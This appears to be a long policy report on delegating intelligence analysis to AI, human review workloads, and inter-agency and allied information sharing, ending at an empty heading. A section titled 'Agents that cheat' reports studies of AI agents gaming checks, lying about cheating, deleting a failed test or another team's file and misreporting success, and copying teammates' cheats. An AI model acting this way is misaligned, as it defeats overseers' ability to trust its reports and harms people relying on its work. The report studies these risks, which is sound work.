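Martin's account of intelligence as delegation can support the view that analysts should delegate to AI only what they can still explain. A policymaker delegates the work of making sense of the world because she can't do it herself, but she can still question the analysts who do it. If an adviser asks why fuel matters more than troop numbers, an analyst who delegated only the translation can answer, while one who delegated the judgement would have to ask the AI.

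Requiring analysts to understand how an AI reaches its answers before they rely on it is too strict. Analysts already depend on things they can't explain, such as how a satellite's sensor works or why a linguist hears sarcasm in a voice, because the specialists have a record of being right. An AI can build a record too, and where its answers can be checked quickly, as with translations and vehicle counts, an agency can measure that record within weeks.

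For mysteries, an AI's track record builds up slowly, which is a better reason to keep the final judgement with an analyst than any claim about what machines cannot do. That reason could weaken. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on some public tests. An agency that scored forecasts on its own questions for two or three years might find that its analysts were making the judgements they reviewed less accurate, as people who work with a better AI often do in experiments on complementarity. The limit on delegation would then have to rest on accountability rather than accuracy.

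### Agents that cheat

A record of accuracy is only useful if the delegate got its results honestly. AI agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means that they satisfy the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios, and the company has published them for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the ranking:

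| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

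The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among nearby models in the table is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by margins of error. An agency that writes one policy for "AI agents" would treat all these models alike. The rates would probably be different in intelligence work, since an agency's tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts.

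An AI agent might cheat at analysis in ways that look like sound work. Suppose it must find a second source for every claim. It could cite a newspaper story that only repeats the first source. Or suppose a program compares drafts with the tradecraft standards, as the CIA's AI coworkers are meant to do, and rejects any that don't state a level of confidence. The agent could get its drafts accepted by adding "we have moderate confidence" to each judgement, whatever the evidence.

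The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor check.

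Agents also misreport their work outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent, for example, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then listed the conversion as complete. Some agents falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work. At a rate of 2%, 1,000 delegated tasks a day would produce about 20 seriously misleading reports of success.

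Telling AI agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the strictest set, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions sometimes increased cheating in four models. The models also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. If an analyst forbids one shortcut, an agent may take another that she hasn't thought of.

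In the planned teams of agents, cheating could also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem, cheating recurred among 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

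So when an officer who runs a team of agents rejects a bad draft, she also has to keep it out of the files the other agents read and save a copy for the auditors. Vaid's agents were solving problems that had automated tests, which most analysis lacks. But agencies that want to check many drafts will be tempted to build such tests.

### Whether human sign-off keeps humans responsible

Plans for delegation usually come with a promise that a person will approve the result. The reasoning goes like this:

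1. The reviewer has time to read what the AI produces.
2. The reviewer can detect a serious error.
3. The reviewer may reject the work.
4. The reviewer is the one who answers for it.
5. So humans remain responsible for the analysis.

The first premise depends on volume. Suppose an agency's AI writes 1,000 drafts a day, of which 20 contain a serious error. A reviewer needs 15 minutes per draft and catches 60% of the errors in what she reads. Reading every draft would take 250 hours a day, the full-time work of about 31 people, and reviewers would still miss 8 of the 20 flawed drafts. The agency could instead have reviewers read a random tenth, or the tenth that software rates most doubtful. The fourth row below assumes that the software's selection contains half of the flawed drafts.

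| Review | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random tenth | 25 | 1.2 | about 19 |
| All drafts | 250 | 12 | 8 |
| Most doubtful tenth | 25 | 6 | 14 |
| All drafts, by two reviewers who miss different things | 500 | about 17 | about 3 |

Reviewers spend about 21 hours for each error they catch, whether they read every draft or a random tenth, so sampling saves time only by letting more errors through. Random samples are more useful for measuring roughly how often the AI makes errors. This would take a few weeks of samples, because on about three days in ten the reviewers would find no error at all. Reading only the drafts flagged as doubtful would reduce the time to about four hours per error, but only if the software can identify which drafts are likely to contain errors.

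Reviewers also reject good work. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 980 sound drafts, that is about 20 a day, more than the 12 bad drafts they catch.

The second premise is weaker than the example's 60% may suggest. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A reviewer sees prose that usually signals careful work. She also reads 49 sound drafts for each bad one, and people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. If her catch rate fell to 30%, full review would let 14 errors through, as many as reviewing only the targeted tenth at a 60% catch rate, and would still take ten times the hours.

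Agencies could measure how many errors their reviewers catch by planting known errors in some drafts, for instance by changing "unlikely" to "likely" or attaching the wrong report number, and counting how many the reviewers find. Someone would have to remove the planted errors before the drafts went anywhere. Without such a test, an agency doesn't know whether a reviewer who signs off on drafts catches nine errors in ten or three. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a similar method to detect cheating by AI agents. It notes that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, so it builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks, and software can tell for certain when an agent has taken one.

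The rules are clear on the third premise. ODNI's Directive 505 lets staff reject an AI's findings "when appropriate", but they may not always be able to do so in practice. A reviewer who finds a doubtful paragraph an hour before the briefing can reject the draft only if the adviser can do without it or somebody can write another. If an agency has moved its analysts to other work because the AI writes 1,000 drafts a day, it may have nobody available to write a replacement, and fewer people who know how. Where software sends products out and informs a person afterwards, people may read them before anyone can reject them.

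The directive also supports the fourth premise, but it spreads responsibility across several people. Staff are accountable for the analysis. They must also understand the appropriate use of every AI system they work with, and they are accountable for keeping to it. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees its systems from start to finish and must set up a process for deciding who is accountable when one produces inaccurate output. When an error reaches the White House, the person at fault might be the analyst who asked for the draft, the reviewer who signed it or the official who approved the system for that kind of work.

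It can be unfair to blame the reviewer for a missed error, even though her name is on the draft. At 15 minutes each, she reads 32 drafts in an eight-hour day. If one draft in 50 has a serious error and she catches 60% of them, she misses one about every four days, or roughly 60 in a working year, even if she is as careful as her colleagues. She should answer for reading with care, but whoever decided on 1,000 drafts a day and 15 minutes per draft is responsible for the eight errors that get through each day.

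A rule requiring human sign-off is enough to make someone answerable for mistakes. But it can't give the reviewer the time or skill to find errors, and without those she has little control over what goes out under her name.

The argument is much stronger when there are fewer drafts. An agency that produces ten important assessments a day can review each one for two hours, a total of 20 hours, which is less time than reviewing the random tenth takes. It could release the products it makes by the thousand, such as vehicle counts and routine summaries, without a signature, and label them with the past error rate for such products and a note that no person has reviewed them. A reader can allow for an error rate of 2% unless a signature leads her to think that someone has checked the product.

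## Why agencies and allies withhold information from each other

An analyst can work carefully with a reliable AI and still reach the wrong judgement because another agency has not shared a relevant report. This problem long predates AI. Agencies have good reasons to withhold some information, since a single leak can get a source killed or ruin a collection system that took a decade to build. They also withhold information for reasons that serve the agency more than the country.

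### Who decides what an analyst may see

Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people see only the secrets their jobs require. The opposite principle, responsibility to provide, is the duty to make information available to others who could use it. Originator control gives the agency that produced information the right to decide who else may receive it.

In the border case, suppose the State Department analyst wants the transcript of the call between two officers. Under need to know, she has to show why her job requires it, whereas under responsibility to provide, the NSA should already have made it possible for her to find the transcript. Originator control still applies after she gets it, so she needs the NSA's permission to quote the call in a paper for the Treasury, even if her readers there have the right clearances and a good reason to read it.

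The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, criticised the "need to know" principle for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need the information. The person who could learn the most from a call intercepted by the NSA might be a Treasury official who tracks fuel purchases, and nobody at the agency may have thought to share it with him.

### What Directive 501 changed

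In January 2009 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 501, *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community*, which was meant to make American agencies share more. The directive treats intelligence as a national asset and gives agencies a "predominant" responsibility to provide it. Analysts have a duty to look for and request information that could help them.

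The directive separates discovery from access. Discovery means learning that information exists, but not necessarily what it says. The State Department analyst might find an entry for an intercepted call between two officers, with a date and a region but no text. She then asks a steward for the transcript, explaining her role and why she needs it. The steward is a senior official who decides on access for the agency that collected the call.

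The steward must accept that her explanation establishes a need to know unless he has specific information to the contrary. He can refuse if a law or court order forbids sharing, or if specific facts show that the risks of sharing "significantly" outweigh her need. He must also consider the risks of refusing, such as a mistaken judgement reaching the president. The directive therefore keeps the need-to-know requirement but shifts the burden of proof to the steward.

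If the steward refuses, he must give written reasons, and she can ask for a formal review. The State Department's intelligence bureau has no review board, so she goes to ODNI's, which includes a member from the bureau. That board tries to settle the dispute with the steward's board, and if the two can't agree, the dispute goes to the Director of National Intelligence. The process is too slow to be much help to someone with a briefing that afternoon.

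The directive doesn't cover purely law enforcement information. An agency head may also exempt information from discovery if revealing that it exists would endanger sources, methods or activities, compromise an investigation, or break the rules on privacy and civil liberties. The exemption stands until the Director rules on it. An analyst can't request a report she can't discover, so the presumption in her favour doesn't help her get the most closely held material. A later directive from ODNI requires agencies to list their data in a shared catalogue, but lets them put exempt data in a separate inventory.

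Directive 501 seems to remain in force. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives, which includes some from January 2025, still shows it with its 2009 date. ODNI was supposed to start evaluating compliance in October 2009, but the results do not appear to be public.

### The leads before 11 September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, American agencies held separate pieces of information about two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications that mentioned men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials were rightly suspicious of them. The NSA could have worked out from its own database that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al Hazmi, but it didn't try because it saw its job as answering requests and nobody had made one. The State Department had a record of Hazmi's American visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and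 on almost the same day. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not notify the FBI either time.

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its report, lists ten missed opportunities. In five of them, officials mainly failed to pass on what they knew, usually from the CIA to the FBI. In the others, they mostly failed to see what the information meant or to plan what to do about it. In August 2001, for instance, the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school. News of the case reached the CIA's leaders faster than it moved up inside the FBI. They had a briefing on it headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and the director of central intelligence heard about it weeks before the FBI's own assistant director for counterterrorism did.

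The commission doubted that watchlisting Hazmi and Mihdhar would have prevented the attacks by itself. Neither was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. Following the two men might have revealed more, but only if the FBI had been patient and hadn't lost them.

### The leaks of 2010

In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing American military records from Afghanistan and Iraq and about 250,000 State Department cables. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from databases on a Secret-level network with hundreds of thousands of users. The State Department had made its cables available on that network as part of the effort to share more information after the 2001 attacks. Manning had the necessary clearance but did not need most of the cables to analyse the Iraqi insurgency. The department responded by cutting the network's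 access to its cable database.

The leak happened more because users could copy cables in bulk than because they could discover that the cables existed. A user who could see only descriptions of the cables, and had to request each text, could not have copied the whole collection unnoticed. Directive 501 also instructs stewards to make as much as possible available for automatic retrieval, which recreates the danger unless someone monitors the downloads, though it allows limits on the number of users when agencies can't audit them all. An analyst reading 200 cables a day would need more than three years to read 250,000, so a daily cap of a few hundred would have hindered very few honest users. It would also have stopped the copying, or at least slowed it a lot.

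The harm to relations with allies is hard to measure. Webb (2010), in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review in a CIA journal of a book by the political scientist James Walsh, asked whether partners would now share less. Writing within weeks of the first cables, Webb predicted that the damage might be limited, because states share when their interests coincide, whether or not they fully trust each other.

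### A report that travelled further than the doubts

Intelligence agencies shared reports from an Iraqi source known as Curveball but left out information that mattered. He was a chemical engineer who told Germany's intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The BND passed his claims to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch did not try to vet him. The WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons, reported in 2005 that the branch regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought that judging him was the analysts' job.

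Doubts about Curveball began early. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the BND had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control". The CIA's biological weapons analysts heard this, but analysts at other agencies did not. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting.

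In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. The estimate cited multiple sources, but one source, code-named Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of those three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same sources at the United Nations in February 2003, and nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball or the fabrication notice.

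A CIA division chief says he warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball shortly before the speech, but McLaughlin doesn't remember being warned and says he would never have let the material through if he had known. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons facilities. Two suspicious trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. The CIA recalled Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

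Sharing the doubts more widely might not have been enough. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about many of them and still believed the source. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, they speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. But analysts elsewhere, who had less invested in the theory, never got to weigh the warnings. An agency that shares a report should include any reasons it has to doubt the source, and any later retraction should reach everyone who received the report.

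### Why an agency withholds what the country would want shared

Suppose that sharing a report has an expected national benefit of 3 and an expected harm from a leak of 2 (the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do). The country gains 1 overall, so the agency should share it. But the agency gets 90% of the blame if the report leaks and only 20% of the credit for the benefit, because most of the credit goes to whoever writes the assessment. For the agency, sharing is worth (0.2 × 3) − (0.9 × 2) = −1.2, so it withholds the report.

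With these shares of credit and blame, the agency gains from sharing a report only if the benefit is more than 4.5 times the harm from a leak, whereas the country gains whenever the benefit exceeds the harm. The agency will therefore withhold every report whose benefit falls between those two thresholds, even if nobody there is lazy or obsessed with secrecy.

Three changes to the example alter what the agency does:

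| | Benefit | Leak cost | Country's gain from sharing | Agency's gain from sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 | Withholds |
| Details of the source removed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | Just shares |
| Penalty of 1.5 for withholding | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 better than withholding | Shares |
| Unimportant report; agency gets 90% of credit, 20% of blame | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | Shares, wrongly |

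Removing the details of the source works best here because it reduces the harm from a leak much more than the benefit of sharing. The 9/11 Commission similarly proposed that each report start in its most shareable form and that users who needed more detail could ask for it, leaving a record of who had looked. But readers may then lack what they need to judge the source, which is how Curveball's reports misled people. The last row shows that an office will share too much if its agency judges it by how much it shares and someone else suffers when things leak.

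The numbers are invented, but both commissions described incentives of this kind. The 9/11 Commission found that people who shared information faced criminal, civil and administrative penalties if it went wrong and few rewards if it went well, while nobody was punished for not sharing. *Information sharing*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's report, agreed that agencies held people accountable for security failures but not for failures to share. It also objected to the word "sharing" because the word implies that the agency owns the information, whereas the commission believed that the government owns it and officials hold it in trust. Individual analysts also worry about credit and promotion.

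An agency can also be blamed for withholding information, as the CIA was after the September 11 attacks. But the risk of blame is a weak incentive to share, because most withheld reports turn out not to matter, and blame for a disaster falls on several agencies, while a leak can often be traced to one.

### Whether more sharing is always better

Sharing helps only if someone outside the agency can use the information. The first few readers an agency adds are usually the ones who need it most, so each additional reader tends to bring less benefit, while the risk of a leak keeps growing. If each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with 100 readers and 63% with 10,000.

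The reader also has to notice the report and understand it. Suppose an analyst can read 200 reports a day and receives exactly 200, of which four are important. Her agency then gains access to other databases, and she receives 1,000 a day, of which six are important. If she reads 200 at random, she will see only about one of the six. The 9/11 Commission sympathised with officers who were "drowning in information". Better search and AI triage can each solve much of this problem, although an AI system needs its own access rules.

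A report shared without the doubts about it can mislead several agencies at once, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. In a December 2002 memorandum, the CIA supported Curveball's credibility partly by noting that several foreign services had judged him credible. At least one of those services was itself receiving reports from him.

Finally, sharing must not cause sources to stop reporting. Suppose that sharing the report in the incentive example also carries a 10% chance of frightening the source into stopping, and that his future reports would be worth 20. That adds an expected loss of 2, so the country now loses 1 by sharing. A source who was promised 20 readers and finds out that 500 people read his reports may well stop, and so may an ally.

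More sharing is not always better. The narrower claim that agencies left to themselves share too little is easier to defend, because it assumes only that they get a smaller share of the credit when sharing helps than of the blame when it does harm.

### Sharing between allies

When information comes from another country, intelligence officers call originator control the third-party rule. A government may not pass a partner's information to anyone else without the partner's consent. If Britain gives the United States a report that would be useful to Poland, the United States cannot forward it unless Britain agrees.

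The rule encourages partners to share, but it can hide where information came from. Suppose Germany tells both Britain and the United States about fuel convoys, and asks Britain not to name Germany as the source. If Britain then gets permission to pass the report on under its own name, the Americans may count one source as two.

The closest arrangement is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of the UKUSA agreement on intercepted communications, which Britain and the United States signed in 1946 and made public in 2010. The partners divided the world into regions and adopted common code words, training and security procedures. They shared a great deal but usually withheld material on commercial matters, sensitive counterintelligence and anything they had obtained from a third state.

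Walsh (2007), in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, explains intelligence-sharing arrangements by the risk that a partner will defect, meaning break the agreement. A sender can invent intelligence, hold it back or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass it to a third party, deliberately or through a spy in its ranks. Secrecy makes defection hard to detect, and hard to punish because a government can't complain publicly about a partner without revealing what they were sharing.

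Walsh argues that governments often deal with this through hierarchy. The stronger state gets the right to inspect the weaker one's work, and in return it offers money, protection or its own intelligence. The Gehlen Organisation, set up in West Germany after the Second World War, was a group of former German officers who knew the Soviet army well. The United States wanted its reports but did not trust the people who wrote them. The CIA paid for much of the work, placed its staff in every department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who the employees were. Britain's interests were closer to America's, so it faced fewer controls. Even so, the agreement with Britain limited who could see the material, and American staff worked at British listening posts.

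Checks could also favour the junior partner. The UKUSA partners expected to exchange most of what they collected, so Britain could treat any large-scale American withholding as a breach.

These are only two cases, told mainly from American documents, and the United States was occupying West Germany when the arrangement began. Walsh accepts that the occupation made control unusually easy. Webb adds that a powerful state isn't always the dominant partner, because it may badly need something only a smaller one can supply. Curveball is a good example. The Gehlen Organisation had become the BND in 1956, free of American control, and the Americans had lost the means of checking they had once insisted on. When the CIA asked for direct access to Curveball in December 2002, the BND refused, though it agreed to let the Americans use his claims in public.

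American rules also keep allies out. Directive 501 gives discovery rights only to "U.S. persons", so a British analyst doesn't have them. Many documents are marked NOFORN, which bars release to foreigners. In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) want the United States to drop the restriction for Five Eyes staff who work inside its agencies. They also want allies to set collection requirements jointly, so that it is clear from the start that the results are for several countries. Sharing with staff inside the agencies is the easiest case, because the host agency can vet and monitor them.

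AI gives allies something new to share. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of an American and an Australian think tank, held workshops in Canberra and Washington with officials and technology companies. Participants saw a gap between the two countries' technical depth in AI. The project warned that if friendly services adopt different tools, or adopt them at different speeds, working together could become harder. It recommended:

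- a regular dialogue on AI, partly led by heads of analysis, and a joint plan to keep the two countries roughly level;
- standards for human-AI teams, including how far analysts answer for what the AI does;
- an exchange of test findings and of methods for stress-testing AI systems;
- a pilot in which a human-AI team tackles a problem that concerns both countries, on a shared secret cloud.

Test findings should be the easiest of these to exchange, since they needn't reveal a human source, though they may expose a system's weaknesses. The shared cloud is harder because any British or Japanese report in it would still need its owner's consent, and one country's spy could reach the other's files.

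These proposals assumed that the two governments would stay close. ASPI's *Australia and the upending of US intelligence* (2026) describes a "seismic shift" in how the United States treats its historic allies and calls for a more hard-edged Australian assessment. The Strategist's *Australia's intelligence community can't meet the AI age with an analogue product* recommends learning about AI from Five Eyes partners but thinking in "sovereign terms". If Webb is right that shared interests sustain these relationships, common software will not make up for losing them.

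### What has made agencies share more

Governments have tried joint centres, staff rotations and shared computer systems. The public evidence is much better on what they set up than on whether people then shared more information.

Joint centres have the best-documented record, and it is mixed. In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence, the National Counterterrorism Center and the Information Sharing Environment programme, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts. The counterterrorism centre absorbed an earlier one, which had brought staff and connections to dozens of networks into one place. But in 2005 the WMD Commission found that staff from one agency still faced legal and policy barriers to another's databases, so an analyst could sit next to someone who had a report and not be allowed to open it. That finding is two decades old, and access may be much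 better now.

The commission was less impressed with the plans around the centre. The agencies had launched more than 100 initiatives since 2001, and an internal working group judged that most would not bring lasting change. The council in charge of the new sharing programme produced milestones but no numerical measures of success, and one of its senior members called the result a "plan to make a plan".

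Rotations send staff to work in another agency for a year or more. American agencies have generally made such a posting a condition of promotion to senior rank. People who have worked elsewhere plausibly know whom to call and what their colleagues need. There seems to be no public study of whether they share more information when they return.

Shared platforms have made sharing easier, but they don't ensure that agencies find or share what matters. Intelink, a kind of secure internet for the agencies, was in use before 2001, and analysts started an internal encyclopaedia, Intellipedia, in 2006. Yet the leads of 2000 were missed because nobody asked the NSA for the answer it had in its database. Counts of users or pages don't show whether important reports are being shared, since analysts could fill a platform with routine material and keep those reports elsewhere. ODNI requires agencies to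 use their common computing environment to make information discoverable, but the requirement isn't evidence that they comply.

Progress is difficult to show partly because of how the agencies are organised. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Intelligence Community* describes them as a confederation of separately managed parts. Directive 501 could supply better evidence than any agency has published, because it requires stewards to justify refusals in writing. ODNI could count requests, refusals and the days each answer took, and have a panel review a sample of refusals a year later to see which had harmed an assessment. It would also have to sample the material that agencies exempt from discovery, because that material is withheld without a refusal.

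## How sharing rules work when AI reads and writes the files

ODNI wrote Directive 501 for people who ask for documents. An AI can read thousands of documents and write a new one, and somebody then has to decide who may read the result. The decision depends largely on whether engineers trained the model on the secret material or the software looks it up for each question.

### Training and retrieval

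Engineers train a language model on secret files by running the text through it piece by piece. The model predicts the next word, and software compares the prediction with the actual word. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual word more probable. After many repetitions, the model has learned names, vocabulary and some of the facts. It can sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word, especially ones that occurred often, even though it doesn't hold copies of the files.

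All users of the model share the same weights, and nothing in a weight shows which report changed it, so the software can't switch off what the model learned from an intercepted call when a user isn't cleared for that call. Withdrawing a report is also hard. If an agency had trained a model on Curveball's claims, it would have had to retrain it after the CIA recalled them, or use methods for making models forget, which are unreliable.

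Retrieval does not change the model's weights. In the border case, when the State Department analyst logs in, the system looks up her clearance and the compartments she may see. When she asks about fuel convoys, it searches only the files she may open. The model writes an answer from the passages closest to her question, and the system then clears them from its working memory. If the agency withdraws a report, it deletes the report from the index, and later answers no longer draw on it.

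The software has to check permissions before it gives the model any files. If it gave the model every relevant file and told it to leave out what the analyst may not read, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction every time. Agencies may be getting better at such checks. An ODNI official told Defense One that the office is pushing "zero-trust" security, in which software checks each request instead of trusting anyone already on the network.

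Even a good permission check can't tell whether an analyst's job requires a particular file today, so it enforces need to know only roughly. Enforcement is even harder when analysts share a system. An AI agent that works for five analysts should read only what all five may read, or one of them will get another's secrets through it. But that limit may leave the agent with less than any of them could use alone. A system that remembers past conversations can also carry a secret from one user to the next, even if it was never trained on that secret.

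### How Directive 505 classifies what an AI writes

Under ODNI's Directive 505, each agency's chief AI officer must decide whether an AI has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all that data. Staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it. If the AI has no such potential, staff mark its output as they would comparable work done without AI.

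The directive refers to data an AI "has been exposed to", which could mean training, retrieval or both. The idea that the test separates the two is an inference. A chatbot trained on intercepts probably fails because it might recite one. But software trained to count tanks in secret photographs can pass, because nobody can reconstruct a photograph from the number it produces. A retrieval model that keeps nothing between questions passes because it can reveal only passages the user may already read, though one with a memory might fail.

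An agency could test a chatbot by adding invented sentences to the training files, each containing a random number, and then prompting the model to complete them. The model fails if it reproduces the numbers, but even if it doesn't, a more skilled questioner might still extract them. The directive requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, whom the Director of National Intelligence appoints, to develop guidelines for this decision and to reconcile agencies' conflicting findings. The guidelines do not appear to be public, and Britain and Australia seem to have no public counterpart to these rules.

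The default marking is very restrictive for models trained on large collections, because a single file can raise the marking of everything the model writes. If one file in 10,000 belongs to a particular compartment and engineers pick 50,000 files at random, the chance of including at least one from that compartment is over 99%. If the training files include material from three compartments, a reader would need to be on all three access lists, and there may be only a handful of people who are.

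The equipment an AI runs on must also be approved for "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals". For example, someone who got a copy of the tank counter could test decoys on it until one worked, without ever seeing a secret photograph.

### The same answer with two markings

The State Department analyst now asks two systems how many fuel convoys reached the border in March. Both answer "fourteen".

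| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Secret material behind the system | Three satellite reports, all Secret | 50,000 reports, some from a Top Secret compartment |
| Could it reveal anything else? | No, it keeps nothing between questions | Possibly |
| Default marking of the answer | Secret | Top Secret, with the compartment's marking |
| Can a Treasury colleague with a Secret clearance read it? | Yes, if his job requires it | No |

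The trained model may have learned the number from the same photographs, but nobody can show that it did. It may instead have learned the number from the intercepted call, in which case the Treasury official would be reading what the two officers said. The analyst can avoid the marking by finding the satellite reports, counting the convoys herself and citing those reports. If she has to do this every time, the model is useful only as a guide to where to look.

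An answer based on retrieved files can't always be shared either. One of the three reports might come from Britain, on condition that it goes no further than the State Department. Directive 505 requires AI to carry such handling conditions forward "as appropriate and feasible". A retrieval system can do this for each file. Once a model has been trained on the report, however, the agency must either apply the British condition to all the model's output or risk breaching that condition.

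It is also unclear whether permission to read a file includes permission to train a model on it. The directive lets agencies train models only on data that they obtained and use in line with law and policy. But an analyst who may read an NSA transcript is not clearly allowed to use it to train a model for 10,000 colleagues. According to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ODNI's guidance on the "subsequent use" of information dates from 2010, long before agencies had large language models to train. Originating agencies could settle this by stating in each release whether it covers training. Meanwhile, an agency can avoid much of the difficulty by using a model that is trained on unclassified text and retrieves classified files instead of training on them.

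### Access, the registry and notice of changes

Under Directive 505, the responsibility to provide covers both the data an AI may read and the output people may see. In principle, an analyst's AI should be able to find any report that she should be able to find. But agencies can still exempt their most closely held material from discovery. The AI will then write a confidently worded answer without that material, and nothing in the answer will show that it is missing.

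The shared registry should make it easier to find out about another agency's models, because staff across the intelligence agencies must be able to find its entries electronically. If a model's existence is sensitive, its entry can go in a separate registry. The State Department analyst who receives a vehicle count can therefore look up the software that produced it, unless that software is listed in the separate registry.

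Congress wants agencies to share the models as well. A law of December 2025, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires officials to identify by 18 December 2026 the commonly used AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse. Each agency's chief AI officer must adopt a policy promoting the sharing of their custom code, models and weights, as far as is practical and consistent with protecting sources and methods. This limit matters more for weights than for ordinary software, because sharing a model trained on secret files may mean sharing parts of those files, and recipients can query the model for as long as they like. Retrieval software and models trained on public text carry much less risk.

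Agencies also depend on models they don't control. Suppose NGA retrains its vehicle counter to recognise decoys. The count at the border drops overnight from 40 to 31, and an analyst at another agency who charts the numbers reports a withdrawal. Directive 505 requires at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could significantly harm another agency's work, and notice of an unexpected one as soon as practicable.

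However, the notice goes to the community's chief AI officer rather than straight to the affected agency, and the officer passes it to the council of agency AI chiefs "as appropriate". The directive only encourages the agencies to discuss the change directly, so the analyst with the chart may never hear of it. NGA may not even know that she uses its counts. The statute that PolicyRisk reprints partly covers this gap by requiring ODNI to set minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems and processes are affected when a model is retrained or retired.

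### Harmless facts that become secret together

Two facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Officials call classifying the combination "classification by compilation", and Directive 505 requires them to consider it when they classify AI output.

For example, a Treasury file records that an official in the foreign country's fuel ministry opened a bank account in Vienna on 3 March. A State Department travel calendar shows that an American diplomat was in Vienna that day. Both files are unclassified and neither is interesting alone, but together they suggest that the official may be working for the Americans.

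A retrieval system checks whether an analyst may read each file, but it doesn't check the new sentence an AI writes by combining two files she is allowed to read. A person could make the same connection, but only after thinking to look for it. If two agencies each hold 1,000 facts, there are a million possible pairs, which is too many for an analyst to check, though software can do it easily. Agencies can't simply forbid AI to combine facts from different places, because that is much of what they want it for.

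It is also unclear who should classify the combined sentence, since neither the Treasury nor the State Department has seen it. The system could hold back any answer that places a foreign official near American staff until a reviewer has looked at it. This would cover the Vienna case, but also every embassy dinner. The system has to hold back many answers about people who are not sources, because delaying only the answers about real sources would reveal who they are.

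### The breach of an open-source system

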